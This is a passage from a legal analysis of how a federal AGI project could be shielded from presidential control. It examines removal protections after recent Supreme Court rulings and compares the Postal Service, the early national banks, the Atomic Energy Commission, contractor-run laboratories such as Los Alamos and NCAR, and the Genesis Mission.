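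Sotomayor thought his reasoning put them at risk. The majority relied on James Madison's chain, in which "the lowest officers, the middle grade, and the highest" all depend on the President. A protected officer in the middle breaks that chain just as a protected commissioner at the top does. According to her dissent, the government's lawyer did not deny at oral argument that the logic of its position extends to inferior officers and perhaps to career civil servants.

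The Constitution lets Congress give the appointment of inferior officers to department heads, and since at least 1839 the Court has presumed that whoever appoints an officer may also dismiss that officer. The President can then dismiss the directors, and the directors can dismiss their own subordinates. Chief Justice Roberts described the problem the same way in 2010, when he objected to a second layer of protection from removal but left the first in place. He left it partly because nobody had asked the Court to reconsider the older cases that allowed one layer, and a party may well ask next time.

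No lower court appears to have settled since June 2026 whether Congress may still protect an inferior officer from removal when the officer's superiors serve at will. The most likely test involves administrative law judges, who hear disputes inside agencies and whom the government may dismiss only for cause. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit held that the SEC's judges had unconstitutional layers of protection, while other appeals courts rejected similar challenges at other agencies. The Justice Department stopped defending the judges' multiple layers in February 2025. Many of the officials above these judges now serve at will, so the multiple layers are disappearing, and the government will have to argue that even a single layer is unconstitutional.

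Until a court rules on that, the safety officer's protection is plausible but unproven. I expect the current Supreme Court to keep some version of Perkins for minor officials, because abandoning it would threaten the whole civil service, but to read it narrowly for anyone who makes important decisions.

### The chief executive's powers

The chief executive is harder to protect than the safety officer. Under the example charter, the chief executive would run the corporation day to day, including hiring researchers, buying chips and deciding what to train next. That is hard to describe as a job with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority.

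The chief executive could still be an inferior officer despite the job's importance, because that status depends on having a superior. Under *Braidwood*, the board would need the power to review any of the chief executive's decisions, but it would not have to review them all. Inferior status only determines who may appoint the chief executive, however. Protection from removal would also require fitting the job within *Perkins* or *Morrison*. *Perkins* involved a discharged naval engineer and *Morrison* a prosecutor with a single investigation, and neither position much resembles the head of a national AGI program.

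A charter could make the chief executive easier to protect from removal by narrowing the role. The board could set the budget, the research plan and the limits on risk, and leave the chief executive to carry out its decisions. But the protection would then matter less, because the important choices would belong to directors whom the President can fire.

### A safety veto that nobody can overrule

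The safety officer has one main task, deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, so the position looks more like the independent counsel's in Morrison. But if nobody in the executive branch can reverse the officer's veto of a release, the officer makes a final decision for the United States. Under Arthrex, a protected officer with that much final authority could not be an inferior officer. The President would have to appoint the officer with the Senate's consent and, after Slaughter, could dismiss the officer at will.

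*Braidwood* offers a possible way around this. The Secretary could block an A or B rating but could not make the task force issue one, and Kavanaugh held that a superior doesn't need the power to compel a subordinate to act. If the charter let the board cancel the safety officer's approvals but not order the officer to approve anything, a defender could argue that the board supervises the officer just as the Secretary supervises the task force.

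That argument has two weaknesses. The Secretary could dismiss the medical experts at will, but this officer would have for-cause protection, so the board would have less control over the officer than the Secretary had over the experts. Also, insurers have no new duty under the task force's ratings when it declines to recommend a screening test, whereas the government can't use a model that the safety officer declines to approve. A court would probably see that refusal as a decision with its own legal effect and ask who can overrule it.

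If nobody could review the safety officer's vetoes, a court could follow *United States v. Arthrex* and let the board review them. The safety officer would keep the job, but the board could overrule the vetoes.

Protection from removal would be easier to defend for an official who only advised the board. Before 2010 the medical task force's recommendations were not binding, and the Supreme Court said its members were not officers then. A safety official who tested models and reported the results would probably be an ordinary employee, and Congress has protected federal employees from arbitrary dismissal since the nineteenth century. Sotomayor fears that Slaughter may eventually undermine that protection too, but it is much less vulnerable than protection for an official with a veto.

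### What a new board could do

Even if the courts uphold the safety officer's for-cause protection, a President who wants a model in military use within the week can still threaten to dismiss the directors. If they give in, the dispute could end in a day, because the President would not have to wait for the Senate to confirm replacements.

An obedient board could get around the officer without firing anyone. If it has the power of review that Arthrex seems to require, it can vote to release the model despite the officer's refusal. It could also move the testing to another office, which would attract less attention.

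The directors would need cause to remove the officer. Disagreement over policy is not enough under the usual wording, and the government did not claim otherwise in *Free Enterprise Fund*. The board could, however, order the officer to sign the approval and treat a refusal as neglect of duty. Refusing would be a strong ground for dismissal if the charter told the officer to follow the board's instructions, but it would hardly be neglect if the charter made the safety judgment the officer's own.

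The more freely the board can give the officer orders, therefore, the more secure the officer's status as an inferior officer, but the easier it also becomes to find cause for firing. The best compromise is probably to let the board use a recorded vote to overrule the officer's refusal, but forbid it to make the officer sign. The officer could then refuse without being fired for it, and the directors would have to approve the release under their own names.

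A board might also invent a reason to fire the officer, such as a mishandled document or a careless expense claim. The officer could sue, but Rebecca Slaughter's case took 15 months to reach its final ruling. Even if a court reinstated the officer, it could not recall a model that the armed forces had already copied.

For-cause protection therefore does more to encourage candor than to give the safety officer control over the project. An officer who can't be dismissed for reporting bad news is more likely to report it, and directors may hesitate to overrule a written warning that a future investigation could find. This protection is valuable against honest mistakes made in haste, but much less useful against a President who knows the risks and wants the model anyway.

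### The Postal Service

The Postal Service is the existing body closest to this design. Until 1971 the Postmaster General sat in the President's cabinet. The Postal Reorganization Act of 1970 placed a board between the President and the Postmaster General, which the Postal Service describes as "comparable to a board of directors of a private corporation," according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Postal Service Board of Governors* (2025). The President appoints nine governors with the Senate's consent. No more than five may belong to one party, and the statute allows their removal only for cause, as PolicyRisk's *§202 Board of Governors* (2026) summarizes. The governors choose the Postmaster General, set the position's pay and term, and can remove the officeholder, according to the statutory text published by Civic Source.

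The Postal Service has one layer of protection, which covers its board. The governors can be removed only for cause, but they can remove the Postmaster General at will. The Ninth Circuit relied on that control in Silver v. United States Postal Service (1991), when it held that the Postmaster General is an inferior officer despite running one of the country's largest employers. The decision supports letting an AGI corporation's board choose a powerful chief executive, but not protecting that executive from the board.

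The governors' protection once had practical value. In his last weeks in office, President George H. W. Bush told them to drop a lawsuit over postal rates or lose their jobs. In January 1993 a federal judge barred him from removing them, though an appeals court later threw out the order as moot because he had left office. A judge would be unlikely to issue the same order today, because Myers was about a postmaster and Slaughter leaves little room to protect the governors. If their protection has gone, there is no layer of removal protection between the President and the Postmaster General.

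Trump has not needed to test this in court to change the board. Heckman and Wagner (2026) reported in *USPS nominations test the future of bipartisan boards* that his administration had submitted only Republican nominees by July 2026. Paul Steidler, an analyst, told them that the nominations should be seen in light of Slaughter, and that the Postmaster General "has a ton of power, relative to the board." Kroesen (2026) reported in *USPS Board Nominations Face Scrutiny as Senate Weighs Lame-Duck Confirmations* that the Senate was still considering several nominees on November 19.

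A dispute over mail ballots shows how the arrangement works under pressure. In March 2026 Trump ordered the Postal Service to withhold mail ballots from voters whose eligibility it could not confirm against a federal list. Twenty-three states and the District of Columbia sued, and a federal court in Massachusetts blocked key parts of the order. In June, Postmaster General David Steiner told a Senate committee that the Postal Service would withhold ballots in states that refused to hand over voter data. On August 21 the Postal Service issued a final rule to carry out Trump's order. A letter published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2026) accused it of violating a court order that was still in force.

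Protecting an official from dismissal lets him refuse the President's orders, but he may not want to. The governors had chosen Steiner, and Trump had no statutory power to dismiss him, yet the Postal Service carried out the President's order. Critics accused Steiner of allowing political interference, while he insisted that he was not political, according to PBS News' *Postal Service leader tested by Trump's mail voting crackdown* (2026). He may have thought that the order was lawful unless a court said otherwise.

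Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi (2026) urged the governors in an August 10 letter to dismiss Steiner, which they could do without proving misconduct. Steiner was still in office in late September. If Congress had given the Postmaster General the protection that the example charter gives its chief executive, the governors would have needed cause to dismiss him, and following a presidential order that the Justice Department was defending in court might not have qualified. For-cause protection would likewise make it harder for an AGI corporation's board to remove a chief executive who sided with a President against it.

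## Could the project claim the Federal Reserve's exception?

The project almost certainly could not claim the exception. On the day it decided Slaughter, the Supreme Court also upheld for-cause protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve. The governors regulate private banks, and that power would ordinarily let the President dismiss them at will. The Court made an exception because independent central banking in America goes back to the founding, and an AGI project has no similar history.

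### The attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook

Lisa Cook joined the Federal Reserve's seven-member Board of Governors in 2022, and her current term runs until 2038. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the President may remove them only "for cause." On August 20, 2025, William Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, published a letter accusing her of mortgage fraud. He alleged that in 2021, before she joined the board, she had claimed homes in two states as her principal residence to get better loan terms. President Trump called for her resignation within half an hour and sent her a dismissal letter five days later. No President had previously tried to fire a governor in the Fed's 111-year history.

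Cook sued, and a trial judge ordered that she stay in office during the case. The government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order, and the justices refused, 5–4, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). Chief Justice Roberts wrote for himself, Justice Kavanaugh and the three justices who dissented in *Slaughter*.

The government argued that courts cannot review a President's finding of cause, and that any concern about a governor's conduct or fitness is enough. Cook wanted a short list of valid causes, such as neglect of duty, that would exclude private conduct before she took office. Roberts rejected both positions. He held that courts can review the finding and that the cause must be substantial. Courts should consider how serious the alleged misconduct is, how closely it relates to the governor's work, and whether the President simply wants a "more congenial" replacement.

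He then decided the application on a narrower ground. Under Supreme Court decisions from 1901 and 1903, an official with a fixed term and for-cause protection is entitled to notice and a chance to respond before dismissal. Cook should have received an explanation of the evidence, a way to answer it and a deadline for doing so, though the exchange could have been entirely in writing. A social media post demanding her resignation did not meet that requirement. Trump may try again to dismiss her after giving her that chance, and the Court did not decide whether the accusation is true or would justify dismissal.

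This part of the ruling could help an AGI corporation's safety officer. The two older decisions were not about banking, so the rule should cover any official with a fixed term and valid for-cause protection. A board that wanted to use a careless expense claim as a pretext for removal would first have to present its evidence and hear the officer's answer. Directors whom the President can dismiss at will would not benefit, because Roberts does not regard a term as fixed unless the law also protects the official from removal.

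### A question the government had not raised

The government accepted that the governors' protection was constitutional. Justice Thomas said in dissent that it was not, and Roberts answered him in a short passage that is now the basis of the exception. Roberts wrote that the founders knew even a suspicion of political manipulation could damage the country's credit, so they kept the first national banks free of presidential control. He conceded that the Federal Reserve is more powerful than those banks, but thought the tradition could be adapted to a modern economy if it preserved the principle that politicians should not interfere with monetary policy.

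Justice Amy Coney Barrett objected that the Court should not have decided the question. The government had expressly waived it, the parties had not briefed it, and the lower courts had not ruled on it. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Gorsuch, would have ruled months earlier on the two points the trial judge had addressed, and would have let Trump remove Cook while the case continued. Kavanaugh replied that leaving the question open after Slaughter would be dangerous, because nobody would know whether the President could fire several governors at once, and markets might panic.

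Barrett also saw a "serious tension" with Slaughter. She asked how history could support both a categorical rule and an exception to it, and whether it might support other exceptions too. The majority did not answer, which gives the designers of an AGI charter some room to argue for another exception. But the Federal Reserve's exception rests on a few paragraphs and five votes, which makes it weak support for a second one.

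Thomas objected on historical grounds that the early banks had no governmental power and did not officially set monetary policy, regulate other banks or act as a lender of last resort. Paul Warburg, the main architect of the Federal Reserve, admired Germany's central bank and ridiculed the American system. The modern board has the kinds of power that made the Federal Trade Commission executive. It writes rules for commercial banks, can fine a bank $1 million a day for breaking its reporting requirements, and can ban people from the industry.

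Thomas is more convincing about what the early banks could do, and Roberts about why the founders wanted private directors to run them. The majority treated that purpose as decisive. An AGI corporation would need the Court to be equally lenient about differences in powers, because no institution of the 1790s had powers like its own.

### The three early banks

During the Revolutionary War, Congress printed so much money that its currency became almost worthless. It responded by creating the Bank of North America in 1781. The government owned part of the bank at first, but private stockholders chose the directors. The directors' public task was to maintain a sound currency. The bank soon took state charters, and its national role ended when the Constitution was adopted.

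The First Bank of the United States followed in 1791, and private stockholders again chose the directors. Alexander Hamilton, the Treasury Secretary who proposed the bank, wanted it under "a private not a public Direction" that could resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies." Congress let its charter expire in 1811, but financial instability after the War of 1812 changed many minds about a national bank, including James Madison's.

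In 1816 Congress chartered the Second Bank. Private stockholders chose 20 of its 25 directors, and the President appointed the other five and could remove them. Roberts himself described this removal power, so he was wrong about those five when he wrote that the directors of all three banks, like today's governors, did not serve at the President's pleasure. None of the banks had directors whom the President appointed but could not freely dismiss, which is the arrangement at the Federal Reserve and in the example charter.

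### How Jackson defeated the Second Bank

Andrew Jackson called the Second Bank a "hydra of corruption." In 1832 Congress passed a bill to extend the bank's charter, and he vetoed it, saying the bank made "the rich richer and the potent more powerful." He then easily won reelection.

The old charter ran until 1836, and Jackson did not want to wait. The bank held the federal government's deposits, and its charter let the Treasury Secretary move them elsewhere if he gave Congress his reasons. In 1833 Secretary William Duane refused to move them, so Jackson fired him and replaced him with Roger Taney. Taney sent new federal revenue to state banks while the government spent what remained in the Second Bank.

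Jackson prevailed without removing any of the bank's 20 private directors. They kept their legal independence, but the bank lost its largest customer and then its federal charter. An AGI corporation that relied on federal money or data centers would be just as exposed if the president could fire the official in charge of them for any reason.

The Second Bank was vulnerable to a veto because its charter expired after 20 years, and renewing it required a President's signature or two thirds of both houses. An AGI corporation could avoid this problem with a charter that had no end date, since a hostile President would then need a new law to abolish it. Such a charter would not protect the corporation's annual appropriations, which would still need a new law each year.

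Roberts blamed Jackson's campaign in large part for the financial panics that followed, from 1837 to 1907. Supporters of presidential control can reply that Jackson took a dispute about a powerful, privately run institution to the voters, and they backed him. If an AGI corporation became as influential as the Second Bank, many people would want a President to be able to do the same.

### What another institution would have to show

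The Supreme Court had left room for the exception in Slaughter, where it reserved the question of functions "traditionally handled outside the Executive Branch." Together the two decisions imply that Congress may protect officials whose function has stood outside presidential control since the founding. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) gives a similar reading. It predicts that the Court will look for founding-era counterparts when it considers other officials, and it describes Cook as the only exception so far.

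The Court has been strict about what counts as a counterpart. In Slaughter, Roberts said the President could have removed the Sinking Fund Commission's members from that work at will. He said the same of two other early bodies, one that handled Revolutionary War debts and one that oversaw the Mint, so a founding-era role in public money was not enough.

Congress might try to avoid the test by giving the AGI project to the Federal Reserve, whose governors already have valid protection from removal. Roberts seems to have anticipated something like this when he wrote in footnote 6 that upholding the Federal Reserve with its existing powers does not suggest that Congress could add regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy." This warning is not a ruling, and it mentions only regulatory powers, but training AGI is far removed from setting interest rates. The attempt could also hurt the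 Federal Reserve, because a President could argue that the new work made the governors removable at will.

### An AGI corporation on the Second Bank's model

Copying the Second Bank's structure is more promising. Suppose the example charter had 25 directors instead of nine. The President would name five and could dismiss them at will. Private stockholders, perhaps universities, pension funds and technology companies, would elect the other 20. The corporation would fund itself from its own revenue and have no regulatory power.

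The project's lawyers could start with Hamilton, who thought that a government in difficulty would always be tempted to misuse a bank, and that even the suspicion of misuse would ruin the bank's credit. A President facing a war or a close election would also be tempted to rush a training run, or to have a model favor the administration. Allies, companies and citizens would hesitate to rely on an AI they suspected of serving one politician. The founders dealt with the bank's problem by putting it under private direction. Congress added a minority of directors appointed by the President in 1816, and in Cook the Supreme Court allowed the tradition to develop along with the economy.

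Even Thomas's dissent would help the project's case. He had no objection to the early banks, because they exercised no executive power and, as Hamilton put it, their rules concerned only the disposition of their own property. A corporation that trained models on its own computers and sold access to them could describe itself the same way.

But that last argument works only if building AGI is not an exercise of executive power, and in that case the corporation needs no exception. If a court decides that it is, the lawyers have only the argument from Hamilton, and there is a strong reply to it. Roberts was speaking only of monetary policy when he said that politicians should be kept away from a tempting instrument. A broader principle would also cover criminal prosecution, tax collection and the Federal Trade Commission itself, since a President could abuse any of them for short-term gain.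 The Court would again have to ask whether Congress had a good reason for independence, which it refused to do in Slaughter.

The government could also offer a closer comparison from the founding era. If AGI is mainly a source of national power, its closest counterparts in the 1790s were the federal armories, which made muskets under the War Department and therefore under the President.

Kavanaugh's practical worry would not help the project either, because banks and investors around the world already depended on the Federal Reserve's independence, and nobody yet depends on an AGI corporation. The project would also struggle to win a majority. The three Slaughter dissenters would probably accept a second exception, but they would need two more justices. Roberts and Kavanaugh are the most likely to join them, but both stressed that the Federal Reserve is unique.

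Copying the Second Bank would also invite political opposition. Investors would choose four fifths of the board, and they might want to release a profitable model as quickly as a President would want to release a militarily useful one. Critics could easily revive Jackson's complaint about the rich and the potent.

The example charter in its original form has an even weaker claim to the exception. The President names five of its nine directors, compared with five of 25 at the Second Bank, and the federal government funds it. Roberts relied on the facts that the Federal Reserve sets its own budget without Congress and that its regional banks are privately owned.

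### The Atomic Energy Commission

Nuclear energy may be a better comparison than banking. Like AGI, it was a new technology with great military and civilian uses, and Congress put it under a civilian commission whose members could be removed only for cause. If that arrangement counts as a tradition of its own, an AGI corporation might claim to follow it.

The protection against removal is fairly clear from the text. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the five commissioners five-year terms, after a shorter initial period, and let the President remove them "for inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." It did not say that these were the only grounds. In 1903 the Supreme Court had let a President dismiss a customs appraiser for other reasons under a law that listed the same three grounds, but the appraiser had no fixed term. The Federal Trade Commission's statute combined those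 grounds with fixed terms, and in 1935 the Court read it as ruling out other reasons. Congress used the same combination in 1946, so it presumably expected the same reading.

The commission had considerable power. It owned the material for bombs and nearly all the plants that could produce it. It decided which researchers received the material, licensed civilian uses and controlled secret information. It also paid outside institutions to do research, and the University of California ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory under contract.

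The rest of the act makes the commission look much less independent:

- The President chose the chairman from among the commissioners.
- The President appointed the general manager, who ran daily operations, with the Senate's consent. The commissioners could only recommend someone for the job or recommend dismissal.
- The President decided at least once a year how much bomb material the commission would produce.
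- If the Army or Navy objected to a decision that affected it, the head of that department could take the dispute to the President, whose decision was final.

The act also gave the President powers over making and delivering weapons. According to The President and the Bomb's web page *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the act has no provision on the use of nuclear weapons, though writers often cite it as the legal basis for a President's authority to launch them. Congress wanted civilians to control the bomb, and the President was the most important of those civilians, so the act limited the military's control over the program much more than the President's.

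The decision to build the hydrogen bomb shows how this worked. In late 1949 the commission's scientific advisers recommended against a crash program, and three of the five commissioners agreed, including the chairman, David Lilienthal, a former director of the Tennessee Valley Authority. In January 1950 President Truman told the commission to go ahead. He did not have to dismiss anyone, because the law left the decision to him.

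A charter on this model would let the board choose the research, run the computers and decide which scientists get access. The President would set the scale of production, appoint the chief executive and decide on military use. This charter would be easier to defend in court than the example charter, but mostly because it drops the safety officer's veto over military use.

### Could a practice begun in 1946 count?

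A strict demand for founding-era precedent would rule out independent agencies for every new technology, since nobody could have set up a nuclear agency in 1789. A defender could say that 1946 was the first real opportunity to create one, and that Congress and President Truman protected its commissioners from removal when they enacted the Atomic Energy Act. Roberts wrote in Cook that the central bank need not be "trapped in amber," and he has often treated long practice as a guide to the Constitution.

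Slaughter makes that argument very difficult, because the Court refused to treat an even older practice, dating from 1887, as its own justification. In Cook, later practice counted because the majority could connect it to banks that the founders had created. The atomic commissioners' protection has no comparable founding-era precedent. Its wording came from the Federal Trade Commission's statute, and the Court has now overruled the decision that upheld that wording.

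The practice also did not last. Congress abolished the commission in the 1970s, and the weapons program ended up in the Department of Energy, under a Secretary whom the President can dismiss at will. The old removal clause survives in 42 USC 5841, but it now covers the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors. Trump ignored the clause when he fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson in 2025. Because the NRC writes binding rules for private companies, a court applying Slaughter would probably strike the clause down.

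## Would a federally funded research center run by a contractor be freer?

A contractor-run center would probably be freer day to day than a government corporation, but a President could more easily redirect it or hand it to someone else. Its director is normally a private employee, so Trump v. Slaughter gives the President no power to dismiss them. But a federal agency pays for the center and decides what it works on, and the President can dismiss the agency's head.

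### The rules for research centers

The United States has about 40 federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). Under section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's general rulebook for buying goods and services, an FFRDC meets a long-term research need that neither the staff of its sponsor (the agency that funds it) nor ordinary contractors can meet as well. It gets unusual access to government data, employees and facilities. In return, it must avoid conflicts of interest, disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor and operate "in the public interest with objectivity and independence."

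The independence clause places a duty on the center but does little to restrain the sponsoring agency. Nothing in the section stops the agency from ignoring the center's advice or cutting its budget after an unwelcome finding. The disclosure rule would also bar scientists from hiding a dangerous training result from the agency, even if they feared what officials would do with it.

An agency can create a center without a new act of Congress. Schwabe's *FAR Part 35* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the old rules with their 2025 replacement, lists the steps. The agency must check that no existing source can meet its need, publish a notice at least 90 days ahead, and notify the White House science office. The agency head then approves the center. The military departments, Homeland Security and NASA must also report to Congress and wait 60 days before spending defense money on a new center.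 If Congress had already appropriated enough money, a President could therefore have an AGI center within months, and a successor could also close it without asking Congress.

The agency and the operator sign a sponsoring agreement, which must cover the center's mission and the division of its assets if the relationship ends. *Sponsoring agreements*, section 35.017-1 of the regulation, limits an agreement to five years, and the agency can renew it for up to five more after a review. The reviewers consider whether the agency still needs the work, whether someone else could do it, and whether the center has kept its objectivity and independence. The head of the agency makes the final decision. If the agency no longer needs the center, another agency may take it over. Otherwise, the center must close in stages.

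A center thus gets credit for independence at its review, but the official judging it may be one the center has annoyed. Five years is also shorter than the seven-year terms in the example charter, and most four-year presidencies would include a renewal date.

A federally funded AGI center could not compete with private companies for federal work, so it could not bid against OpenAI or Anthropic to supply the Pentagon with a model. It also could not engage in "quantity production or manufacturing" unless Congress authorized it. It is unclear whether running a model for millions of users counts as quantity production.

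Executive branch officials write these rules, so the President's appointees could delete the independence clause that an AGI center would rely on for protection, though normally only after public comment. In 2025 officials began an overhaul that Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* calls the most significant in the regulation's 40 years. The interim text kept the substance of the FFRDC rules in plainer words. The White House budget office, OMB (2026), has since proposed a "sunset process" with a review of the regulation at least every four years.

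### Who owns the laboratory

Contractors run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories. At most of the department's laboratories, the government owns the buildings and equipment, and the contractor supplies the managers and staff. The department's standard clause, *Federally funded research and development center sponsoring agreement*, makes the operating contract the sponsoring agreement.

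Some other centers work from premises that the operator owns or rents. RAND, a nonprofit that runs several centers for the military and Homeland Security, has its own offices and many other clients, so it would lose income but keep its staff and buildings if the government ended its contracts. An operator dropped from a national laboratory would have to leave the laboratory behind. An AGI center would probably follow the Energy Department's model, because it would need computers worth many billions of dollars, which few universities could buy for themselves.

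### From the President to a scientist at Los Alamos

A presidential order to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, would go first to the Secretary of Energy and then to the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which manages the Energy Department's weapons program. Federal officials at a field office would then turn the order into instructions under the lab's contract.

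The order would then pass from the government to the contractor, Triad National Security, a company that the University of California, the Texas A&M University System and the research nonprofit Battelle set up to run the laboratory. Triad employs the director and the scientists, who work under several layers of managers.

The President can dismiss the Secretary and the administrator but nobody at Triad. No special law created the company, and the government does not appoint its board, so it is private under the Lebron test. Its employees are not officers of the United States. The director therefore doesn't need for-cause protection from Congress, and a court applying Slaughter would have no such protection to strike down.

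The Energy Department's standard contract gives the department other means of control. The laboratory cannot start a task until a federal contracting officer authorizes it. If the two sides cannot agree on the scope or cost, the officer can set the terms alone. The contract also bars Triad from replacing "key personnel", including the director, without the department's approval.

The department can even force a director out. With the Secretary's approval, the contracting officer may require the contractor to take an employee off the work, including its most senior person for serious failures of performance. The director therefore has something like for-cause protection, though it comes from a contract. A President who wanted a director removed would have to work through the Secretary and find a failing, or persuade Triad to make a change that it could present as its own idea.

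The agency's strongest tools affect the company, not just one person. It can reduce the contractor's fee, ask Congress for less money, or open the contract to other bidders when it expires. It can also terminate the contract "for convenience", paying the contractor's costs without having to show that the contractor did anything wrong.

### How the University of California lost sole control

The University of California ran Los Alamos alone for 63 years, and for most of that time the arrangement looked permanent. It began in 1943 as a wartime convenience, because scientists preferred working for a university to working for the Army. General Groves kept so much control over the project that Robert Underhill, the university official who handled the contract, learned only months later that the laboratory was designing a bomb.

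The university lost its exclusive position because of management failures. In 2002 investigators found that employees had misused government purchasing cards and that equipment was missing. The laboratory then fired two of the investigators, and its director resigned. In April 2003 Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham announced that others could bid for the contract when it expired. The next year a new director halted nearly all work at Los Alamos because two classified disks seemed to be missing, though investigators later concluded that the disks had never existed.

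In December 2005 the department chose a company that the university had formed with the engineering firm Bechtel and two other partners. The company took over in June 2006. After a drum of radioactive waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground repository in 2014, the department cut the company's fee for that year by about 90% and later declined to extend its contract beyond 2018. Triad, whose three partners again included the university, replaced it that November.

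People who favor presidential control can reasonably count this as a success. Officials answerable to the President twice replaced an operator that had performed badly, while most of the scientists kept their jobs and the weapons work continued. A nine-member board with for-cause protection would have been much harder to replace. The same history is discouraging for anyone who wants an AGI contractor to resist a President, because the department showed it could replace even the laboratory's founding operator.

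### The attempt to break up the National Center for Atmospheric Research

The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), in Boulder, Colorado, shows what can happen when the government's complaint is not about performance. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, established it in 1960. The University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR), a nonprofit consortium of 129 colleges and universities, has always run it. UCAR won NSF's last competition to manage the center, which covered 2018 to 2023 with a possible five-year renewal. Its agreement now runs until September 30, 2028.

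UCAR held title to NCAR's supercomputing center in Cheyenne, Wyoming, which had served 3,752 researchers in a year. NSF had paid for the construction, and the agreements allowed it to direct UCAR to transfer the building to someone else, so holding title gave UCAR less of an advantage over Triad than it seemed to.

The pressure came from the White House. Budget director Russell Vought approved a breakup of NCAR as early as November 2025, according to a draft memo reported on by AIP, a physics organization that covers science policy. Vought announced it on social media on December 16, before anyone had told NCAR or UCAR. In January, NSF published a *Dear Colleague Letter* that gave the public until March 13 to submit ideas for restructuring the center. On February 12, NSF told NCAR that it had already decided to move the supercomputing center to a new operator.

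At a meeting in March, UCAR's leaders asked an NSF official for the reason, and he answered, "Because NSF has said so," according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2026). NSF had also forbidden NCAR and UCAR to comment publicly on the restructuring without its approval, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to operate objectively and independently. Replacements for UCAR were already available. Eos' *Trump Administration Plans to Break Up NCAR* reported that the University of Oklahoma and a private contractor were among the bidders to manage NCAR, and that the University of Wyoming, at NSF's request, planned to propose taking over the supercomputers.

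UCAR sued on March 16, alleging that the government was punishing Colorado, according to the Climate Litigation Database's summary of the complaint in *University Corporation for Atmospheric Research v. National Science Foundation* (2026). President Trump had attacked the state's governor for refusing to release Tina Peters, a former county clerk imprisoned over conduct related to the 2020 election, and Vought announced the breakup the next day. UCAR also complained of extra reporting demands and the loss of a separate climate research agreement with the government's weather and ocean agency.

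On June 1, 2026, Judge R. Brooke Jackson barred NSF from taking the supercomputing center away from UCAR during the lawsuit. He relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to give reasons for important decisions. NSF had given none, and it had ignored its own deadline for public comments. Jackson also saw evidence that the dispute with Colorado had influenced NSF's decision.

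UCAR won because of how NSF made the decision, and Jackson did not hold that UCAR had a right to keep the center. He acknowledged that NSF might have reached the same result after reading the comments. A more patient agency could collect complaints about an operator, wait for the comments and write a plausible explanation. NSF could also let the agreement expire in 2028.

The ruling came too late to prevent some of the damage. UCAR had lost eight people from its computing laboratory between December and April and 25 more from other units. It estimated that replacing staff would take six months to three years. Waldman (2026), in *A judge said the Trump administration can't dismantle a weather research center*, reported that equipment was up for sale and that several important projects had stopped. An AGI center would be even more vulnerable to staff losses, because private laboratories would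 hire its best researchers as soon as its future looked doubtful.

Jackson's order covers only the supercomputing center. On August 20 the Environmental Defense Fund sued over other parts of the plan. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) alleges that officials have decided to end NCAR's climate research and close its Boulder headquarters. In September NCAR (2026) was still inviting its scientists to apply for time on the supercomputer, and the Climate Litigation Database listed no later ruling in UCAR's case. NCAR has therefore survived so far, but with fewer staff and an uncertain future.

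### Would a court protect an AGI contractor?

An AGI contractor might get less help from the courts than UCAR did. UCAR has a cooperative agreement, a form of federal financial assistance, while the operators of Energy Department laboratories have procurement contracts. Disputes over procurement contracts normally go to a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims. These can award money but will rarely order an agency to keep a contractor, and money would be of little use to a contractor trying to prevent a reckless deployment. In two emergency orders in 2025, the Supreme Court suggested that many challenges to canceled grants belong in the Court of Federal Claims too.

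The First Amendment offers some protection against retaliation. On November 16, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the administration's appeal over canceled grants to University of California researchers, according to The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026). That left in place a Ninth Circuit ruling that agencies likely violated the researchers' freedom of speech by cutting grants because they associated the work with diversity programs. An AGI contractor could cite that ruling if an agency punished it for publishing a warning. Its claim would be weaker if the agency punished it for refusing to train a model, because that is closer to refusing to do the job.

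Outsiders may also struggle to find out what an operator has agreed to. During the dispute over NCAR, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, had to ask NSF to publish the management agreement, according to the group's *Amid Federal Moves to Dismantle Premier Atmospheric Research Center*. A statutory charter is public once Congress passes it, whereas an AGI contract might be secret even if it contained the most important limits on the project.

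### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, the federal government's closest existing effort to a national AGI project, already relies on contractor-run laboratories, and the President's appointees direct it. Trump launched it by executive order on November 24, 2025. The order told the Energy Department to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a shared platform where researchers could train AI models for science and use AI agents to run experiments. It gave the department 270 days to demonstrate the platform on at least one scientific problem.

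The President can dismiss all three officials who lead the mission. The Secretary of Energy is responsible for carrying it out and may delegate its daily management to a senior political appointee. The department chose Darío Gil, its under secretary for science, for that role. The President's science adviser provides general leadership and coordinates the other agencies.

The order does not shield the mission from White House control. Scientists at Argonne or Oak Ridge work for contractors, but the Secretary sets the mission's priorities and the rules for owning and licensing what it produces. The mission's purpose is scientific discovery, and the order does not mention AGI. But an administration that wanted a national AGI project could expand the mission with another executive order and whatever money Congress had provided. It would then have both the computers and a chain of command ending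 at the White House.

### An AGI laboratory under contract

Suppose Congress dropped the example charter's corporation and instead paid a group of universities to run an AGI laboratory for the Energy Department. The government would own the computers and probably the model. Under the department's usual terms, the government owns the technical data and software that a contractor first produces under the contract. A court would probably treat a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves, as either technical data or software.

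Ownership would be more complicated if the laboratory started from a company's model. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, but running it there did not transfer the company's rights to the government. If an AGI project retrained a private model, the license would determine what the government could do with the result. The company might then have more power than the universities to refuse a use.

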